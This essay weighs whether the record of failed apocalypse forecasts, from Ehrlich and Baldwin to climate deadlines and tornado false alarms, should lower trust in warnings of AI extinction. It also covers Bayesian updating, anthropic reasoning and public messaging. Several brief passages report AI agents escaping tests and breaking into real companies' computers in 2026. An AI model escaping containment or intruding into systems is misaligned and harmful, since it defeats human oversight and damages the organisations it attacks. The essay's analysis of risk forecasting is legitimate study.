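Brand's question is fair to Ehrlich, who said famine was coming whatever anyone did. Yudkowsky said everyone would die if someone built a superhuman AI, and he asked governments to prevent it, so he is a poor example of a fatalist. Nobody has built such a system, so the years since 2023 haven't tested his claim. He once came close to naming a date, though. Pessimists Archive quotes him as giving children conceived in 2022 "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Most of those children are due to start kindergarten in 2028. If they do, it should count a little against him, but "a fair chance" is too vague a forecast for their survival to refute it.

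In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, places AI at the end of a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". He worries that exaggerated fear will lead to laws that stifle economies and hurt the poor most. But he makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers a real threat to human existence even though it never came. He judges that warning by what the weapons could do. He doesn't examine the AI warnings in the same way, and simply says they have "no basis in fact".

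Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, is the most careful of the three. Landau-Taylor thinks that fears of technological apocalypse have spread in much the same way since the First World War. In his account, thinkers describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then argue, on looser assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. They add caveats, which activists, journalists and novelists leave out. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. According to Landau-Taylor, the mistake each time is to infer that a catastrophe is coming soon because it is possible. Readers can check for that error, but he concedes that they still have to judge each forecast on its merits.

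### What can a list of failures show?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, discussed this kind of argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He was answering someone who had pointed out that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. Alexander could not see why this should reassure anyone about AI, and tried several ways to make sense of the argument.

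The coffee story may prove that people sometimes fear harmless things, which hardly anyone denies. Alexander admitted that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. That story shows only that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible.

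Or perhaps the story is meant to remind listeners of many other false alarms, so that they treat a new alarm as probably false. This works only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander could name plenty of ignored dangers, including tobacco and leaded gasoline. He also considered whether the story might be one small piece of evidence among many. He answered that anyone who looks for examples on one side will find some, so one found that way should hardly change a listener's mind.

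Readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten offered better versions of the argument. One suggested, as a rule of thumb, that most threats don't materialize when the people announcing them "stand to gain from you believing them". The rule fits the heads of AI companies, but people can also gain by denying a danger, as tobacco companies did. Another reader thought the argument was really aimed at long-range prediction by experts. Alexander had cited the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as mass deaths that people foresaw, but the reader knew someone who would reply that nobody foresaw them far enough ahead. That objection is stronger, but it applies just as much to experts who predict that AI will be safe.

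Researchers have tried to compare the number of false alarms with the number of ignored dangers, though Alexander doubted that anyone had. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and checked them decades later. Another researcher had already drawn up the list, so Mazur could not choose cases to suit a conclusion. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

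In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. They agreed about only four, including the American swine flu scare of 1976, in which the government's response caused some deaths. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unclear. Their total understates how common false alarms are, because they counted only cases in which regulators had acted. This excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

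These studies show that warnings in general are often right. They provide much less evidence about forecasts of apocalypse, because a warning about a sweetener is very different from one about the end of civilization.

People who defend the doomsayers choose their examples too. In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 points out that machines did put textile workers out of work and coffeehouses did help revolutionaries. But algon33 concedes that people who feared these changes got many details wrong and underestimated the benefits. None of the examples resembles human extinction. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) describes a book by two security experts, Richard Clarke and Randolph Eddy, with seven case studies of accurate warnings that people ignored. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) credits Clarke and Eddy with choosing their warnings well, but is not convinced that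 they explained how they chose them.

Some of the forecasts that critics list as failures also look more accurate when checked. Lewis cites a pundit's 2019 forecast that tens of millions would soon die in the next pandemic, and answers that Covid killed seven million in three years. Seven million is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit wasn't far off.

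Landau-Taylor includes the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who warned in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mostly through air attacks. Civilization survived, and aircraft caused only a small share of the deaths. But the war came seven years later and killed about 7% of Europe's people. Anyone who had ignored Baldwin because earlier alarms were false would have been badly unprepared.

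### Successes that leave no trace

Successful warnings can also end up on lists of failures. One of Alexander's readers complained that people who deny climate change cite the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug as false alarms, although experts had fixed both problems. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, and governments agreed to cut them in 1987. Y2K is harder to judge than the ozone case. Another reader remembered that roughly half of small businesses had done nothing about the bug, and was still puzzled that so little went wrong for them.

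As the earlier Bayes example showed, if people heed a warning and no catastrophe follows, that is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Ehrlich can't use this defense, because plant breeders had developed the new wheat before he wrote. People warning about AI can't use it yet either, since no government has halted AI development. If governments did enforce a halt and no catastrophe followed, people could argue for decades about whether the halt had been necessary.

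If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so the record would contain no successes however sound such forecasts were. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on past events therefore systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) raised the same problem when discussing fears that a particle collider might destroy the planet. It proposed a way to cap the rate of cosmic catastrophes without relying on humanity's survival so far as evidence.

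In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas denies that the historical record is biased in this way. An example shows why someone might agree. A man drinks from a bottle that may contain poison and wakes up the next day. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think the bottle was safe, because he was more likely to wake up if it was. Similarly, eighty years of survival with nuclear weapons is some evidence against a very high yearly risk of extinction from them.

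Survival can therefore count against an extinction forecast only after the forecast's date has passed or its condition has been met, and nobody has built a superintelligence yet. A lack of survivors can't explain Ehrlich's record, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to witness it.

### Which forecasts do the AI warnings resemble?

The argument from past failures also depends on which forecasts someone puts in the same class as the AI warnings. They have something in common with both *The Population Bomb* and the Russell–Einstein Manifesto:

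| | *The Population Bomb* | Russell–Einstein Manifesto | AI warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Unconditional, with dates | Conditional, without dates | Mostly conditional, with few dates |
| Confidence in the worst outcome | Certain | Possible | From possible to nearly certain |
| Who gave the warning | A biologist writing about farming | Eminent scientists, including nuclear physicists | AI researchers, company heads and outside critics |
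| What already existed | A growing population and recent bad harvests | Hydrogen bombs | AI agents that have escaped tests, but no superintelligence |

Yudkowsky resembles Ehrlich in his near-certainty and his willingness to accept drastic measures. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 is much closer to the 1955 manifesto. But that comparison gives AI forecasters mixed support, because the manifesto's signatories were right that fallout was far more dangerous than people had supposed but probably wrong that it could kill everyone.

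The choice of reference class can change the answer greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence about AI is ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who starts from Mazur's record, in which 18 of 31 warnings were valid, should then be about 93% sure of the danger, while someone who starts from a class in which one forecast in a hundred came true should be about 9% sure. Other people compare AI to a more intelligent species displacing a less intelligent one, and start from a very high probability.

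In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander attacked the idea that people should assume AI is safe because so few things threaten to kill humanity. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few would take comfort from the low rate of past extinctions.

Alexander was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander had grossly misrepresented him and had not engaged with "historical reasoning". Cowen also suggested that people can't do more for safety until they have seen more progress. Cowen is right that historians do more than count cases, but a historical argument against the AI warnings still has to show which past cases resemble AI, and how.

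### Repeated alarms about a growing danger

Alexander returned to the subject in late 2024 in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten. In his example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and a doctor warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 milligrams and again at 500, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

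The doctor said only that some dose would kill and that nobody knew which. Alexander thinks AI safety researchers are in the same position when critics mock them for worrying about each larger model in turn.

Alexander also worked out how quickly trust should fall when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two theories, one that each step carries a 2% chance of disaster and one that it carries none. After three steps without disaster, belief in the first theory should drop only from 50% to 48.5%. Alexander contrasts this with a pundit, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the winners will set up a dictatorship. Suppose Penny puts the chance at 90%, and a listener at first gives equal weight to her view and to the view that the chance is almost zero. The listener's estimate of the chance of dictatorship should fall from 45% to 0.09% after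 three normal elections. By this reasoning, Ehrlich should have lost nearly all his credibility on famine by the early 1980s, because he had been certain.

Critics in the comments objected that Alexander had assumed what he needed to prove, since every drug is toxic at some dose but people disagree about whether AI will ever be catastrophic. One reader asked how many safe doses it should take before the doctor admits that the drug is harmless. Another answered with the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. The first day without the event should barely change that person's confidence, but after 990 such days it should have fallen to about 50%.

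False alarms therefore count most when the period in which the forecaster expected the event is nearly over. With AI, nobody knows when that period ends. The commenters could not settle whether to measure progress toward the danger in years, computing power or training data. The critics' best point is that a forecaster who never says how capable a dangerous system would be can postpone the danger forever, as Ehrlich's defenders do when they say he was merely early. Forecasters who want people to trust them should say what kind of system would change their minds if it behaved well, and how long it would have to do so.

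Another reader argued that people get better at defending themselves with each step, so that many people with slightly weaker AI systems could stop someone with a stronger one. But this defense works only if the weaker systems do what their owners want, and whether they would is part of the dispute.

Alarm can also grow for good reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040 and a 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, for a total risk of 5%. If someone does build it, a sensible observer's estimate of the risk should double to 10% before it can fall. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, but he also warns that people who think a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to grow less worried as evidence comes in. If they keep growing more worried, their reasoning may be flawed.

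### What the record does support

The older cases give good reason to ask AI forecasters for more than a list of famous signatures. They should explain how the catastrophe would happen, give evidence for each step, and make claims that others can check before it is too late. Mazur's study supports this advice. He found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government agent or an advocacy group. The amount of publicity made no difference. For AI, this means giving more weight to experiments on how models behave than to open letters from campaign groups.

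By these standards, some AI forecasters do much better than others. *AI 2027* contains dozens of checkable claims, and its team has published its misses and revised its dates. Yudkowsky has explained his mechanism at length but offers few claims that anyone could check before the catastrophe he predicts. Ehrlich had a mechanism and a deadline, and when the deadline passed he called his book too optimistic. Forecasters who respond to failure like that deserve less trust the next time, whatever their subject.

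The same rule applies to skeptics. In 2023 Pessimists Archive argued that computers' success at chess was little evidence of how they would perform in the real world, because chess has fixed limits and a program can practice against itself millions of times. A reader replied that this might only explain why computers mastered chess first, and that messier tasks might take longer. Three years later, AI agents broke into real companies' computers. People who relied on the chess argument should now be less confident in it, though those attacks don't show that AI will kill everyone.

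A long record of failed forecasts is a reason to start out doubtful, but it can't establish whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 50%. That depends on whether training gives AI systems lasting goals that people don't want, and whether people could correct or contain such systems. Researchers have to answer both questions by studying AI, because evidence about earlier forecasts, such as the size of India's wheat harvest in 1970, doesn't bear on them.

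## What false alarms and missed dates do to credibility

Most research on how people respond to false alarms is about the weather, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and soon learn which ones were wrong. About three in four tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms. Forecasters worry about a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop taking shelter after enough false alarms.

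In some places, people do ignore alarms after repeated false ones. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm kept going off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents, but nobody came.

### Tornado warnings and deaths

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates, allowing for differences such as the storms' strength and the length of the warning. They estimated that where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more. But places with many false alarms may differ in ways the economists could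 not measure, such as how well houses are built.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found that people in counties with more false tornado alarms were no less likely to report taking protective action. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states and matched the answers with five years of warning records for each person's county. On average, nearly 90% of a county's tornado warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Respondents knew little about their county's record and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. An earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues discuss, also found that people did not know their local false alarm rate, but in that survey the rate still predicted whether they acted.

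Simmons and Sutter's comparison has gaps, but its death counts are stronger evidence than people's accounts of what they did in a storm, which they may misremember. False alarms probably do make people somewhat less likely to respond, but far less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, where the villagers stop coming. Research on hurricanes also suggests this, since most people who evacuate unnecessarily say they would evacuate again.

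Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more storms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for a warning anyway, and Simmons sees merit in the change.

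### Salting the roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory study of the effect. In it, 354 psychology students played the manager of a road company over 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in game money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer advised most of the students when to salt, and the researchers varied how likely freezing had to be before it advised salting. They also told some students the chance of freezing.

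The temperature dropped below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The last two columns show average trust in the forecasts, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely):

| Chance of freezing needed for advice to salt | Times the computer advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
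| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Students who received the most false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less than those in the two middle groups, and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no measurable difference. Telling students the probability helped more: they followed the advice more often, made better decisions, and trusted it slightly more.

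Giving people a probability can also make their decisions worse. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes earlier versions of the game in which the possible loss was six times the cost of the salt, so salting made sense once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw that number salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. They apparently thought a one-in-five chance was too small to bother with.

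*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar experiment, in which probabilities were more effective than recommendations alone at getting people to take precautions. Advice to act without a probability implied more certainty than the forecaster had, so each false alarm did more damage to the forecaster's credibility. A forecast that gave both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each.

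### How far this applies to extinction

A household may hear dozens of tornado warnings, each over within hours, so it can learn how often they come true. Nobody can do that with forecasts that AI will kill everyone, which may cover decades. Taking shelter also takes a family only a few minutes, while an AI halt would require governments to agree and whole countries to give up years of progress. The numbers from Alabama or a salting game therefore can't show how much trust an AI campaigner would lose after a missed date.

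The arithmetic of the salting game does apply to catastrophes. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from taking the precaution. When salt costs $1,000 and prevents a $5,000 loss, it is worth salting whenever the chance of that loss is above 20%, even though most of the resulting alarms will be false. If a government thinks a catastrophe would do 50 times as much harm as a halt, it should act on any danger above 2%. A government that faced a hundred separate dangers just above that level would act needlessly in about 98 cases.

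Anyone who takes extinction seriously should expect to raise many alarms that come to nothing. Forecasters can defend that record if they gave a low probability each time, such as 2%, rather than claiming to be certain.

### Seventy-nine climate apocalypses

The closest evidence on forecasts of apocalypse comes from David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University, who collected 79 predictions of climate-change catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 predictions were wrong, according to a university announcement reproduced in Michie (2021), *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*. Fischbeck was as troubled that so many predictions admitted no uncertainty about the date as he was that they had failed.

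A perfect record of failure is less striking than it sounds. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) points out that people observe apocalyptic forecasts "only in their failure", since a successful one would leave few people to observe it. The count also does not show whether the planet is warming, or whether these predictions made anyone stop believing climate scientists.

They also found that apocalyptic forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online. Scientists mentioned it far more often than other people, so the most visible forecasts often came from the least qualified people. Together with the salting experiments, this suggests that including a probability makes listeners trust a warning more but reduces the number of people who hear it.

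Rode advises scientists to make modest predictions first, because he expects people to trust a forecaster's big predictions only after the modest ones have proved accurate. Fischbeck wants regular forecasts of many climate variables, with stated uncertainties, so that the public can learn how accurate each forecaster is.

Climate campaigners have also set deadlines for action, which are easy to confuse with predicted dates of disaster. In 2018 the United Nations' climate panel reported that to keep warming to about 1.5 °C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions to roughly 45% below the 2010 level by 2030. Headlines turned this into twelve years to save the planet. If emissions are still high in 2030, the world will have missed the target and future warming will be worse, but no catastrophe is due that year. People who remember only the headline may still count it as a failed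 prophecy. A campaign that says "we must halt AI by 2028" runs the same risk.

### The quarrel over short timelines

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a big step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces 20 interviews, quotes the reactions of two of President Trump's advisers. David Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan said that the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong".

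*AI 2027* had forecast superintelligence for the end of 2027, which was still more than two years away, but it was already losing credibility with these officials because progress looked slower than people expected. Kokotajlo called the advisers' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, worried that the shortest timelines risked a "boy who cried wolf" moment when their dates arrived, after which people might stop listening. She was not arguing for complacency. In the first post on her Substack, in 2025, she recalled that forecasting human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim. A writer in 2016 had needed 8,500 words to argue that there was more than a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025, she told Obsolete, most estimates ranged from the next few years to 20 years. If the public remembers only the earliest date, it may dismiss people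 whose estimate was 2040.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized claims that AGI is near, expects a similar loss of trust and points to another harm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he suggests that talk of imminent AGI made American officials more eager to control the technology. He thinks this may partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pushed Anthropic so hard to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Marcus is guessing at Hegseth's motives, and Hegseth might have wanted those uses anyway, but a government that believes a decisive weapon is two years away has a reason to race for it.

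Forecasters can defend publishing dates by saying they believe them. When a critic asked whether *AI 2027* used a near date to frighten people, a member of its team said he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. Over the following year he had moved his estimate back by about a year, to a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Publishing a later date to protect his reputation would have misled his readers, and he would have lost more trust if they had found out.

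The date also brought the scenario attention. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, according to Matteo Wong's *Atlantic* article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Few officials read technical papers on AI safety, and a vague warning would probably not have reached him.

Others would rather stop debating timelines. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, argues that most changes in timelines make no difference to what people should do. She concedes that a forecast like *AI 2027* can help with outreach, but she wants an indefinite pause on the most advanced models until it is safe to proceed, whether the danger is three years away or fifteen. Stuart Russell similarly told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

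Elmore's position protects a campaign from a missed date, but politicians who hear that the danger may be fifteen years away can leave it to their successors. Campaigners who take this position also give up the credibility that a good forecast can earn. If they never say what will happen next, people have no reason to trust them more when events go badly.

The forecasters have fared better since 2025 than Sacks expected. AI has advanced more slowly than in the scenario, but AI agents broke into real companies in July 2026, and that September Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence". The officials who had called the warnings wrong now worked for a government that treated the subject as urgent. Still, the attacks probably did more than anyone's timeline to create that urgency, and Toner's fear was about the end of 2027, which has not arrived.

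Even then, people may disagree about whether the forecast failed. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, questions whether "AGI" still has a clear meaning, since today's systems are already general in incomplete ways. A date is useful only if it is attached to an event that both sides would recognize. "An AI agent takes over a million computers without permission by June" would be much easier to check than "AGI by June".

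### Certain doom, or a risk people can reduce

Forecasters who claim near-certainty lose much more credibility when the disaster doesn't happen. Scott Alexander's examples showed that if disaster fails to occur three times, we should lose nearly all trust in someone who put the chance at 90% each time, but hardly any in someone who put it at 2%.

Warnings stated with near-certainty may still persuade people at the time, but there is little evidence that they do. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned that people who stayed behind faced "certain death". LeClerc notes that 40% of residents ignored the evacuation order, though nobody knows how many would have stayed after a milder warning. Most of those who stayed survived, which would not have made the phrase more convincing in the next storm.

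Soares tested a confident message on a friendlier audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), he and Kestin surveyed attendees before and after a Harvard event about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went on unimpeded, which is very high but well short of the certainty in the book's title. Yet 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so many of them did not need to be certain to want action. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the result shows little about the wider public.

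Near-certain forecasts can also make listeners give up. In August 2025 Soares told The Atlantic that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place. He may have meant only that engineers could not solve the problem soon enough, which would be a reason for a halt. But a reader could easily conclude that nothing would help, as Ehrlich's readers could when he wrote that no crash program would prevent the famines. Readers who believe that have little reason to support a halt, so a campaign for one has to make its forecast conditional, with catastrophe likely if companies continue and much less likely if governments stop them.

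That version has a drawback too, because opponents can attack its second half by arguing that a halt would fail or that China would ignore it. Campaigners then have to defend a policy as well as a prediction. Unlike fatalists, they have to explain, for example, how inspectors would find a hidden data center.

### What moves people to support regulation

Extinction may be the wrong risk to start with for most audiences. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives.

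That test compared messages with each other, so the extinction message could rank last and still persuade some people. In a small pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% more supportive of federal regulation. People often report a change of mind when asked right after reading an argument, so the lasting effect is probably smaller.

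*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzes survey data on European rules. People who were more interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about the rules, but this did not directly make them more supportive. Their support depended more on whether they thought existing rules went far enough. The paper also points to trust and the credibility of institutions, and a string of missed dates could hurt a campaign in both respects.

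Support can also fall. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive messages reduced support for regulation. The experiment did not concern extinction, but AI companies can presumably make a similar appeal by promising medical advances.

Many Americans say they would accept strict limits on AI without believing that superintelligence is close. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. A majority also thought superhuman AI would eventually be built, so people can support a pause even if they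 don't expect to prevent that. The institute campaigns for such limits, and respondents who support a pause may change their minds when they hear its drawbacks.

The most recent tests took place in July and August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to small groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with every group. It began with present harms such as lost jobs and damage to children, moved on to OpenAI's escaped agents, and only then reached future catastrophes, so listeners heard about something that had already happened before they heard a forecast. The groups were responding to a case for safety guardrails, which are much easier to support than a halt.
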